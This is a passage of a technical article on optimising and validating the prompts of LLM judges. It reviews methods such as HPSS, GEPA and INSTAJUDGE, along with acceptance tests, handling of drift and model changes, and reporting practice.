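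Here is an invented example, with correlations multiplied by 100. The current prompt scores 50 and uses a 1–5 scale, which has an advantage of −1, so the same prompt with an average scale would score about 51. HPSS switches to a 1–10 scale and the prompt scores 56. The new measurement of that scale's advantage is therefore 56 − 51 = +5. The previous estimate was +2, based on one trial, so the average is now +3.5.

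| Scale | Before | After the trial | After shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | −3 | −3 | −3.3 |
| 1–5 | −1 | −1 | −1.3 |
| 1–10 | +2 | +3.5 | +3.2 |
| 1–50 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1–100 | +2 | +2 | +1.7 |

This treats an option as having roughly the same effect whatever else the prompt contains, which is often untrue. When GPT-4o-mini rated the complexity of stories, the best prompt found put the story first, then the rules, and the task last, even though that order was the worst of the six for this judge on average across tasks. HPSS can still find such exceptions because it runs every prompt it considers keeping.

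### How much HPSS gains

Wen and colleagues tested HPSS with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 14B, on five datasets of summaries, dialogue replies, stories and descriptions generated from data. They used half of each dataset for validation and half for testing. The average correlation with human scores was 0.41 with the MT-Bench prompt and 0.52 with HPSS, and the relative improvement averaged 29.4%. One of the ten combinations of judge and dataset improved by 65%, largely because it started at only 0.24.

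They gave most of the rival optimisers the same budget of 71 prompts. The averages below cover both judges and all five datasets:

| Method | What it changes | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench prompt | Nothing | 0.41 |
| APE | Wording, rewritten by an LLM | 0.45 |
| OPRO | The eight factors, chosen by an LLM that sees past scores | 0.47 |
| Stepwise greedy | The eight factors, one after another | 0.47 |
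| Greedy | The eight factors, changed at random | 0.48 |
| HPSS | The eight factors, guided by advantages | 0.52 |

A plain greedy search over the same factors achieved nearly two thirds of HPSS's gain, so most of the benefit comes from having labels and a good set of options. Changing only the wording achieved about a third of the gain. This result may understate what rewording can do, because the two judges, neither a strong model, wrote the new versions themselves.

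The comparison does not include ZEPO. The nearest equivalent is APE, which also rewords the prompt but uses human labels to select the wording. The results therefore do not show how much accuracy ZEPO loses by not using human labels.

The gains were smaller in pairwise judging, where Wen and colleagues tested only Qwen. Accuracy on MT-Bench comparisons rose from 76.5% to 78.9%, and OPRO did equally well. On LLMBar, whose wrong answers are superficially appealing, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 77.8%, but a hand-designed prompt reached 72.4%.

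Some options were consistently bad. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own reference answer while rating, its correlation with human labels was about 0.22 lower than with no reference. The 1–3 scale was the worst for both judges, probably because it leaves many texts tied. Asking for an explanation made little difference on average, while ten worked examples helped GPT-4o-mini and hurt Qwen. Most of these effects varied so much between tasks that running the search is a better way to choose a prompt than relying on the averages.

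Wen and colleagues also argue that Qwen 14B with an optimised prompt outperforms the 72B version with a hand-written one. It did so on three of the four datasets. For the fourth, a set of hotel descriptions, their comparison lists 0.431 for the 14B model, but elsewhere in the paper that is GPT-4o-mini's score. Qwen 14B scored 0.366, practically the same as the 72B version's 0.362.

The search cost about $8 per criterion with GPT-4o-mini, so the labels are likely to be the main expense. In a test on two datasets, HPSS still outperformed the hand-designed prompts when the validation set was cut to 10% of the data.

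### Choosing which items to label

A team that has no labels yet can choose which items to label. *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization* (Zhen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, developed during work on a health-coaching chatbot at Samsung, where only experts could supply the labels. In each round, the method selects a batch of items that differ from one another and on which the judge is uncertain.

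The uncertainty $U(x)$ of an item is the sum of two variances. One is the variance of the judge's scores at four temperature settings, and the other is the variance across five rephrasings of the item. If the judge gives an item 3 at every temperature, the first part is 0. If it gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first part is 1.25. For variety, a program sorts the items into five clusters by meaning and calculates the entropy $H$ of the selected batch, which is highest when the batch is spread evenly over the clusters. The method then picks weights $w_x$ between 0 and 1 that maximise:

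$$\lambda \sum_x w_x U(x) + (1-\lambda) H$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the importance of uncertainty relative to variety. The items with the highest weights go to the annotators.

Rephrasing is a questionable test for some criteria. A rephrased summary may be more or less fluent than the original, so a change in its fluency score does not necessarily mean the judge is unsure. Reimplementing the method also requires care because the published pseudocode sets the uncertainty scores at random, which contradicts the text.

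Once people have labelled the batch, one LLM performs three jobs. As the judge, it scores the items. As the reflector, it compares its scores with the human ones and notes the prompt's faults. As the updater, it uses those notes to rewrite the prompt. In Zhen and colleagues' illustration, the first prompt asks only how likely a text is to contain hate speech. People give high scores to two texts that present stereotypes as plain observations. The reflector notes that hate speech can be implicit, and the updater adds this to the prompt.

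The full labelling budget was half of the training items, spread over fifteen rounds. With all 1,600 SummEval summaries and a 60% training share, this means 32 labels per round and 480 in total. Zhen and colleagues tested four judges, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and averaged five runs of each experiment. They plot the errors without giving exact figures. Active selection gave the lowest squared error in most rounds, and its advantage was largest early on. After five rounds, with about 16% of the training items labelled, it reached an error that random and density-based selection needed 32% to 50% of the items to match. The errors converged in later rounds, as fewer useful items remained.

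Part of the drop in error may come from correcting the scale. The example prompt for SummEval asks for a score from 0 to 5, although the human raters used 1 to 5, and it doesn't define consistency. Almost any labelled examples would help with both problems. A measure such as rank correlation would show whether the judge also got better at ordering the summaries.

In some experiments the error rose again in later rounds. Zhen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the prompt accumulates rules that suit the labelled items but not new ones, and they recommend stopping after about five rounds. However, they describe no validation set, and if they chose the stopping point by looking at the test curves, the reported error is slightly too low. Their method also adopts every rewritten prompt without checking that it improves on the last one.

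### Learning from written feedback with GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a general prompt optimiser released in 2025, adds such a check. It also works from written feedback, but it keeps a pool of prompts instead of one.

In each round, GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of training items. It gives an LLM the judge's complete output for each item, including any reasoning, together with feedback on what went wrong. The LLM diagnoses the mistakes and writes a new prompt, which GEPA runs on the same batch. If the new prompt scores higher than the one it was based on, GEPA scores it on the validation set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise, GEPA discards it.

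Written feedback contains much more information than a score. From a comment such as "the annotator preferred B because A gets the date wrong", an optimiser can infer that the prompt may need a rule about dates, which it could not infer from an accuracy of 70%. Evaluators who plan to use this kind of optimiser should ask annotators for a short reason with each label.

To choose the next parent, GEPA looks at which prompts do best on each validation item, not just at their averages. Here are three invented prompts on five labelled pairs, where 1 means that the verdict matched the label:

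| Prompt | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Q does at least as well as P on every pair, so GEPA no longer considers P. It keeps R despite R's low total because only R gets pair 5 right. The remaining prompts form a Pareto set, meaning no other prompt matches or beats any of them on every pair. GEPA picks each one with probability proportional to the number of pairs on which it is best or tied for best. Q is best or tied on four pairs and R on two, so GEPA picks Q as the next parent two thirds of the time.

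A greedy search like ZEPO's would keep only Q and might get stuck on small variations of it. R may contain a useful rule that Q lacks, and a revision of R could keep that rule while fixing R's mistakes.

The same feature makes the pool sensitive to bad labels. If the annotator made a mistake on pair 5, R stays in the pool only because it repeats that mistake. Judges' verdicts are also noisy, so a poor prompt can stay in the pool because of one lucky answer.

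### Matching the annotators' strictness

In *INSTAJUDGE*, Jang and Silavong (2025) try to make the judge as strict or lenient as the people it replaces. Their library, built at J.P. Morgan, needs 20 to 50 labels and puts some of them in the prompt as worked examples. If 60% of the human scores are 2 out of 4, about 60% of the examples will be too, and every score gets at least one example. For scores, matching the human distribution is a more sensible target than a uniform distribution.

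The method draws ten such sets of examples and keeps the one on which the judge makes the most mistakes, on the assumption that this set is the most useful for improving the judge. This also favours sets with wrong labels, since a correct judgement counts as a mistake when the label is wrong.

Jang and Silavong tested the method with GPT-4o on eleven measures of quality from four business datasets. Combined with an optimised instruction, the method raised agreement with humans by an average of 64% over a prompt without examples. Two results that started close to zero inflate this average, including one that rose from 0.045 to 0.261. Without them, the average gain is about 34%. The rival methods that also supplied examples gained less, but half of their eight examples came from an LLM, while all eight in the new method had human labels.

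On JudgeBench, the judge picks the better of two answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With 30 training labels, accuracy on knowledge questions rose from 36% to 57%. Coding and mathematics had only six training labels each. Accuracy on coding did not change, and accuracy on mathematics fell from 40% to 33%, a difference of two questions.

The mix of labels in the examples can also mislead a judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of "yes" verdicts among four worked examples for a judge that accepts or rejects answers. With mostly "yes" examples, the judge accepted about 82% of answers on each of two datasets, 27 and 16 percentage points more than with unskewed sets. Its kappa with human labels stayed near 0.2, no better than with balanced examples. An equally strong skew towards "no" did not make the judge stricter. Copying the annotators' label distribution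 therefore changes how lenient a judge is but does not necessarily improve its individual verdicts. A small labelled sample that happens to contain many good answers could make the judge too lenient.

### Searching over models and settings together

The best prompt depends on the model, so it makes sense to search over both. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) combined 80 prompts with seven open models, four temperatures and the option of averaging over both answer orders, which gave 4,480 possible judges.

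They ran every judge on 400 comparisons with human votes, the best 1,200 judges on 1,200 comparisons, and the best 400 on all 3,548. In choosing which judges to keep, they favoured those that no other judge beat on both accuracy and cost. This took about 4.7 million verdicts instead of 15.9 million and cost roughly $2,000. They estimate that testing as many judges with the methods of two popular leaderboards would cost $2 million. Dropping weak judges early reduces the cost by only a factor of about three. The rest of the saving comes from using cheap models and comparing verdicts with individual human votes, which avoids rebuilding a whole leaderboard for each judge.

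The output format mattered almost as much as the model. In the best format, the judge scored each response from 0 to 10, and the higher score decided the winner. Averaging over both orders of the responses improved accuracy, while higher temperatures reduced it. Asking for an explanation or for the judge's own answer also reduced accuracy, although newer models that reason at length may respond differently.

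Whether the search improved overall accuracy is less clear. On 3,000 new comparisons, the selected small, medium and large judges matched the human vote 45%, 47% and 49% of the time, compared with 33% for random verdicts. On a different sample from the same source, Qwen2.5 with a default prompt had matched 45%, 48% and 50% at similar sizes. The comparison is inexact because the samples differ, but it gives no sign that the search beat a reasonable default, and the main benefit may have been lower cost.

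### Judging images

A method that learns from the judge's mistakes has to show them to the optimiser, which is difficult when the judge rates images. Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026) state in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* that models reason much worse once a prompt contains more than five to ten images. Replacing the images with ordinary captions saves space but loses details that affect the rating, such as a misshapen hand.

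Their method, BLPO, therefore optimises two prompts. An inner loop tries different instructions for describing the images and scores each one by how much the judge improves when the optimiser uses the resulting descriptions. An outer loop uses the best descriptions to rewrite the judge prompt. The judge still receives the original images.

On a set of safe and unsafe images, BLPO raised the F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, from 0.65 to 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.63 to 0.83 for Llama 4 Scout. The best rival optimiser came within 0.02 of BLPO for both models. Judges still did poorly on harder tasks, even with a better prompt. When Qwen rated images on a seven-point scale, its accuracy rose from 8% to only 14%, the same as random guessing.

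### Learning a prompt that is not text

A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Soft prompt tuning adds vectors that don't correspond to any word and adjusts them by gradient descent so that the model's answers better match the labels. The model's weights stay fixed, but the evaluator needs access to them to calculate the adjustments.

In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained 32 such vectors for each combination of judge and criterion, using 9,615 chatbot replies that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Agreement with human ratings on new replies improved for all four judges on all three criteria. For Qwen 3.5 0.8B, Krippendorff's alpha on bias rose from −0.76 to 0.75.

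A negative starting score like this means the judge did worse than chance, sometimes for simple reasons. On the toxicity scale, 5 meant harmless, but Llama 3.1 8B partly applied the scale in reverse. Reversing its scores raised its agreement from −0.54 to 0.39 without any training. Giving Qwen 3.5 9B the annotators' full guidelines instead of a short rubric raised its agreement on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76.

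After training, Qwen 9B agreed with people more than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three criteria. Those two models received only the short rubric, so they might have matched it if given the full guidelines. Janusko and colleagues tried two ways of initialising the vectors and reported whichever did better on the test set, which slightly inflates the results.

The training taught more than the correct direction of the scale. Random, untrained vectors did worse in nearly every case, and the toxicity vectors also improved agreement on a separate dataset of toxic language. With Qwen 9B, the vectors worked just as well without the written rubric. This makes soft prompts hard to check, because nobody can read the vectors to see whether the judge still applies the intended criteria.

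### How little a small test establishes

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, built a judge for an AI assistant used by chemists at AstraZeneca. Five experts rated the assistant's answers to 30 questions on four criteria. Adding some of these ratings to the judge prompt as examples raised the judge's agreement with the experts' majority vote from 0.80 to 0.86.

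Questions that supply the examples cannot also be used to test the result. If ten questions remain for testing, they give 40 ratings, and an improvement of 0.06 amounts to two or three ratings. If the figures are read as shares of matching ratings, a judge that matches 86% of 40 could have a true rate from about 72% to 94%, which includes the original 80%. The real uncertainty is greater because the four ratings of one answer are related.

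Even if the researchers ran both prompts on the same items, they would need about 300 ratings to reliably detect a gain from a prompt that corrects 10 of every 100 verdicts and makes 4 others wrong. The improvement in the drug-discovery judge may well be real, but the test was too small to distinguish it from luck.

### What labels cannot settle

The experts in the drug-discovery study often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.63 on whether an answer was complete, but only 0.12 to 0.27 on the other three criteria. One expert judged that the assistant had done less than its role required in 1 of 30 answers, while another judged so in 13. Granqvist and colleagues attribute this to different readings of the rubric. Optimising the prompt to match the majority vote would teach the judge whichever reading was more common among the five experts. It would be better to clarify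 the rubric and collect new labels before optimising the prompt.

Matters of taste may have no single correct label. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to reproduce the distribution of human answers instead of the most common one. This brought the judges' distributions closer to the human ones while maintaining accuracy, but it requires training the model and collecting several labels per item.

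Annotators can also share a bias. Salinas and colleagues report that always choosing the longer answer matches the human label 60% of the time on the test set for PandaLM, an earlier judge model. GPT-3.5 matches it 63% of the time and GPT-4 67%. We cannot tell from the labels alone whether the longer answers were better or the annotators liked length, a problem Xu and colleagues showed for the verdicts of LLM judges. Optimising a prompt against these labels would reward the judge for preferring long answers in either case.

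Reviewing the labels catches only some mistakes. In Jang and Silavong's business datasets, one person labelled each item and a reviewer checked the label, agreeing 93% of the time. The reviewers saw the original label and its justification, which probably made them more likely to agree. Review also misses mistakes that both people would make.

Optimising for human agreement may worsen some biases but not others. Among Salinas and colleagues' finalists, judges that agreed more with people also reversed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places (correlation −0.79). Position bias can't help a judge match human votes when the order is random, so the search should favour judges with less of it. A preference for length or style can raise agreement if the annotators share it, and Salinas and colleagues warn that their method may strengthen such preferences. They suggest adding these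 biases to the search as further objectives. An evaluator could measure length bias on pairs like Soumik's, which need no human labels.

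## Testing an optimised prompt and keeping it valid

A prompt search improves whatever its objective measures, but it can make the judge worse in other ways. The evaluator therefore has to compare the winning prompt with the one it would replace, using items not used in the search. The evaluator also has to repeat the tests once the judge is in use, because the texts being judged, the model and the prompt can all change.

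### Five acceptance tests

| Test | What the evaluator runs | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Human agreement | Both prompts on the same unseen labelled items | The gain seen during the search shrinks to almost nothing |
| Paraphrases | Several rewordings of the winning prompt | The winner beats the old prompt, but its paraphrases don't |
| Swap test | Every pair in both orders | More verdicts reverse than under the old prompt |
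| Controlled pairs | Equally good responses that differ only in length or formatting | The judge picks the longer or more formatted response more often than before |
| Second judge | Both prompts on another model | The gain disappears or becomes a loss |

If a prompt fails and the team tries others on the same unseen items until one passes, those items have become a validation set, and the team needs new ones for the final test.

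The paraphrase test also needs repeats of the identical prompt, so that the evaluator can subtract the judge's noise. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests a fixed prompt with typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and treats a complete rewording as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. If a line break changes many verdicts, the optimised prompt is too fragile to use. If the gain disappears when the prompt is fully reworded, it probably came from a quirk of one wording or from luck.

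A highly accurate judge still needs a swap test. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight judges from two model families. MiniMax-M2.7 had the highest accuracy on one of their datasets, yet it changed 14.7% of its verdicts on another when the answers were swapped. They also describe a fault in their debate experiment, where the program recorded an A whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict. In a swap test, that rule would make every unreadable pair of verdicts look like a preference for slot A.

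A prompt that fails on a second model may still work on the first. The failure means the search tuned the prompt to one model, so the team should expect to repeat the search when it changes models.

### A worked example

Here are invented results for a team that wants to replace the prompt of a pairwise judge. The team has 500 unseen pairs with human labels, 100 controlled pairs for length, and another 100 for formatting. The judge cannot declare a tie.

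| Test | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 71% | 76% |
| Same, averaged over five paraphrases | 70% | 75% |
| Verdicts that reverse after swapping | 18% | 12% |
| Formatted response chosen | 55 of 100 | 57 of 100 |
| Longer response chosen | 52 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Agreement with people, second model | 70% | 72% |

The new prompt corrected 60 verdicts and made 35 others wrong, a net gain of 25 verdicts, or 5 points. The standard error of that difference is about √95, or 10 verdicts, so luck is unlikely to explain the gain. The new prompt also still works when paraphrased, and it reduces position bias. But the judge now picks the longer of two equally good responses 71% of the time.

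The gain came from the labelled pairs in which people preferred the longer response. Agreement rose from 74% to 86% on these 300 pairs but fell from 66.5% to 61% on the 200 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response.

The new prompt may still be acceptable for ranking models that write answers of similar length. If the team used it to train a model, that model would learn to write longer answers, so the team should reject the prompt and add length bias to the search as a second objective. Setting limits before seeing any results, such as rejecting any prompt that shifts more than 10 of the 100 controlled pairs, makes it harder to excuse a failure because the average went up.

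### When the incoming texts change

Passing these tests shows that a prompt works on texts like those in the tests. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when later texts are different. It used 600 German and English e-commerce conversations in which people had rated a chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge had to predict the average of the three ratings.

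Each run was a stream of 500 chatbot turns. After items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, an optimiser could revise the judge prompt using the human ratings so far. The researchers compared five optimisers, alone and in sequence:

- GEPA rewrites the prompt from written feedback on the judge's mistakes.
- Rubric Synthesis has a stronger model write twelve scoring rubrics, then keeps the best of those and the current one.
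- SIMBA adds rules or worked examples drawn from earlier items.
- Simulated annealing changes one worked example at a time and sometimes accepts a worse set, so that it doesn't get stuck.
- The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) estimates which sets of worked examples are likely to score well.

The judges were GPT-5.4 nano and a compressed version of Gemma 4. Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the distribution of human scores after item 214, between two scheduled passes. The results below are for two configurations with GPT-5.4 nano on one of three types of stream. Error is the average distance from the human score, and each figure is the median of three runs.

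| Items | Rubric Synthesis: error | Compared with unoptimised prompt | GEPA: error | Compared with unoptimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the shift | 0.37 | 58.0% lower | 0.39 | 52.8% lower |
| 215–265, just after it | 0.66 | 12.1% higher | 0.61 | 1.1% lower |
| 266–417, after the next pass | 0.69 | 10.8% lower | 0.58 | 16.5% lower |
| 418–500, after the last pass | 0.52 | 24.9% lower | 0.61 | 16.3% lower |

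Before the shift, five of the six configurations in this test had cut the error by more than half. Just after the shift, two of them did worse than the unoptimised prompt. By the end, all six beat the unoptimised prompt again, but five did so by a smaller margin than before the shift.

The percentages overstate the optimised prompts' decline, because the unoptimised prompt improved at the same time. The figures imply that its error fell from about 0.85 to about 0.6 at the shift, so the new items happened to suit it.

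On another type of stream, the same rubric configuration did much worse. Its error rose from 0.36 to 1.10 at the shift and then to 1.33 after the next pass, more than twice that of the unoptimised prompt, before falling to 0.44. The first pass after the shift may have made things worse because of how it chose its prompt. By default, an optimiser tested candidate prompts on the previous pass's training items. At item 265, those were items 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so the optimiser picked the new prompt by how well it handled the old texts. Anyone who re-optimises a judge after a change should test the candidates on recent items.

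Kleinkop and colleagues also replaced the fixed schedule with a trigger that started a pass whenever the error over the last 20 items reached 0.4. This lowered the rubric configuration's error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47. GEPA's error fell to 0.49, from either 0.59 or 0.55; the paper gives both figures for what appear to be the same scheduled runs. With a slower trigger, which used a window of 50 items and a threshold of 0.6, the rubric configuration's error was 0.56, slightly worse than with the schedule.

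Some of the benefit probably comes from optimising more often rather than from better timing. The overall error stayed above 0.4 even in the best case, so the fast trigger could start a pass as often as every 20 items. That would be up to 25 passes, compared with six on the schedule.

The experiment covers one benchmark, with only three runs per condition. It also gave the optimiser a correct human rating for every item immediately, whereas real feedback is often late, missing or disputed. A team that collects ratings for 5% of its traffic would need 400 items to fill a window of 20 ratings.

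The starting prompt was also weak. The version in the appendix covers only bias, although the target included toxicity and personalisation, and it includes an instruction to compare several inputs, although the judge receives only one response. Almost any feedback would improve such a prompt, so optimisation would probably improve a carefully written prompt much less.

### Moving a prompt to another judge

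The best optimiser in PromptOps depended on the judge. Across all streams with a shift, GEPA followed by TPE had the lowest median error with GPT-5.4 nano, while SIMBA was clearly best with Gemma 4. In an earlier screening of 23 configurations, only two, both using Rubric Synthesis, gave an efficient trade-off between error and cost on both judges. Three runs are too few to rank the optimisers exactly, but a team that changes its judge may also need a different optimiser.

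Transfer between judges also matters when a team uses a judge's scores to improve another model's prompt. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, optimised the prompts of four models that answered Swiss law exam questions. In each of six rounds, a model criticised the weak answers and edited the prompt to address the criticism. One set of prompts used scores from a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and the other used scores from a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. The researchers then scored both sets with both judges on 2,541 new questions. The table gives the gains over the original prompt, on a scale of 0 to 100:

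| Answering model | Lenient judge's prompt, scored by lenient judge | Lenient judge's prompt, scored by strict judge | Strict judge's prompt, scored by strict judge | Strict judge's prompt, scored by lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.45 | +7.17 | +3.40 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +3.50 | +2.79 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.51 | +3.92 | +4.72 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +12.06 | +5.97 | +5.77 |

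For all four models, prompts optimised with the lenient judge and scored by the strict one gained more than prompts optimised with the strict judge and scored by the lenient one. This comparison slightly favours the lenient judge's prompts, because the strict judge gave lower initial scores and so left more room for improvement. But when the strict judge scored both sets, the lenient judge's prompts still did better for three of the four models. If each search had mainly fitted its own judge's preferences, the strict judge's prompts should have scored higher there.

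The wording of the prompts suggests a reason. The strict judge's feedback led to narrow rules, such as a warning not to stray from one article of the criminal code to two others, while the lenient judge's led to general outlines for a legal answer, which suit more questions.

Elganayni and colleagues recommend optimising with lenient judges, but their evidence is thin. They tested only two judges, which differ in much more than leniency, and appear to have run each search once. Optimising against the lowest score from a panel of judges raised the panel's score for Qwen3-32B's answers by only 0.79 points.

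Optimising an answering system against a judge also teaches it that judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to ten questions with the largest gains and found the new ones more detailed and legally plausible. Every improved answer was also longer, and the judges sometimes noted the wordiness but never marked an answer down for it.

Ten answers chosen for their large gains cannot show how much of the average gain was real. The transfer results make it unlikely that the gain depends on one judge's quirks, but both judges may favour long, structured answers. Having lawyers mark a random sample without knowing which prompt produced each answer would provide much better evidence. A team that optimises against a judge should at least check the result with a different judge and some human marking, neither of them used in the search.

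### Small edits can undo earlier successes

People keep editing prompts after testing them, often to tidy them up. In a workshop paper, *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Zhu (2026) measured the effect of such edits on a prompt that requires answers in three sections. LLM judges marked the format as broken in 8 of 48 assessments when the prompt stated the format explicitly, and in 34 of 48 when the prompt only implied it. The average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10.

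Editing the judge prompt can be just as disruptive. Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight saved answers under three versions of the judge prompt, and the average scores were 0, 8 and 10. The judge marked the format as broken in all eight answers under the first version and in none under the other two. The eight assessments from the first version appear to be among the 34 above, so that prompt probably created some of the reported failures. Zhu advises teams to keep to one version of the judge prompt and never to pool scores from different versions.

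Edits that sound like improvements can also help one task and harm another. Commey (2026), in *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, added generic rules to the prompts of two small models and ran 30 test cases per task. With the added rules, Qwen 2.5 7B returned valid structured data in 22 cases instead of 4, but answered from sources with the required citations in 9 cases instead of 26. Llama 3 8B improved from 19 to 22 on the citation task. These prompts were for answering, not judging, but a judge prompt also has to produce a readable format while following specific criteria.

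Which prompt looks better can depend on how a program reads the output. An earlier version of Commey's paper reported that generic rules lowered Llama's success at extracting data from 100% to 90%. In the newer version, a fuller set of instructions raised it from 0 of 30 to 28 of 30. The test cases changed, but most of the reversal probably comes from a stricter check that rejects correct data if the model adds any text around it.

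To catch such regressions, a team can keep a fixed set of items that the current judge prompt handles correctly and test every edited prompt on it before adopting the edit. The team should count both the verdicts that the edit corrects and those it breaks, because the average shows only the net change. The set should include items that test the output format.

### When the model changes

An unedited prompt can stop working when a new model runs it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) used a fixed prompt to score machine-learning research proposals with three open models and their successors. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, even though it wrote a different justification for each.

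Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the variation in Mistral's scores. The standard deviation rose from 0.31 to 0.53, but was still at least 42% below the older model's. The same rewording had no effect on the older model. The best wording for one version of a model can therefore be a poor choice for the next.

Zhang and Yang also report that 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed when Mistral 3.2 replaced 3.1. Their repeat runs imply that about 45% would have changed if the same version had scored the proposals twice, so most of the turnover was not due to the upgrade.

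They propose a check of about 200 calls before a new version goes into use. The new judge scores a fixed set of items, some of them known to be good or flawed, and the evaluator asks three questions in order:

1. Does more than half of the set get the same score, or can the judge barely separate good items from flawed ones? If so, don't use the new version.
2. Does it rank the items more differently from the old version than either version does from its own repeat? If so, rescore everything or keep the old version.
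3. Do more than 10% of items move across the pass mark? If so, adjust the scores to the old scale.

A small check can underestimate the effect of changing models. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of the 48 test items crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% of items in a larger pool. Adjusting the scores reduced the larger pool's figure to 19%.

A provider can also change a model without announcing it. A team that sees its product's scores fall then has to work out whether the product got worse or the judge changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. The items and labels never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the labels and the judge's scores must come from the judge. The method detected an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs.

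The choice of statistical test matters because monitoring is continuous. Repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level after every new item raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Li uses a test that controls the overall false-alarm rate however often someone checks.

Even a small fixed set is useful. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had every judge rescore the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. The only problem this revealed was an obvious one, that a provider had withdrawn one of the models partway through. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendations, records the judge's identity with each run's scores and compares them with earlier runs.

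### What to record and report

Other people can interpret a judge's results only if they know how the team produced them. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer a list of 45 questions for documenting an LLM judge, from the purpose of the evaluation to plans for maintaining or retiring the judge. For an optimised prompt, the most important details are:

- the full judge prompt, including any worked examples
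- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of use
- the temperature, the output limit and whether the model could reason before answering
- the rules for ties, refusals and unreadable output
- how many prompts the search tried, which labels it used and why it stopped
- the number of repeats, and the results over several wordings

Requested settings don't always take effect. For each call, Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded whether they had requested no reasoning and whether the model reasoned anyway. One of their 25 judges also did not accept the temperature setting and ran at its provider's default. Yang and colleagues recommend saving the raw outputs too, because their debate program had not saved them and they could not tell how often it had filled in a default verdict.

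For the invented example above, a short report could look like this:

```
Judge: [model and dated version], [provider], 1-3 December 2026
Settings: temperature 0, reasoning off, output limit 1,024 tokens
Prompt: version 4, full text attached
Search: 71 prompts tried on 400 labelled pairs; stopped at fixed budget
Agreement with people: 76% on 500 unseen pairs (old prompt: 71%)
Five other wordings: 75% on average, range 73-77%
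Identical repeats: 97% of verdicts the same
Order swapped: 12% of verdicts reverse
Equal-quality pairs: longer response chosen in 71 of 100
Unreadable output: 3 of 500, counted as wrong
Not suitable for: training, or comparing models that differ in answer length
```
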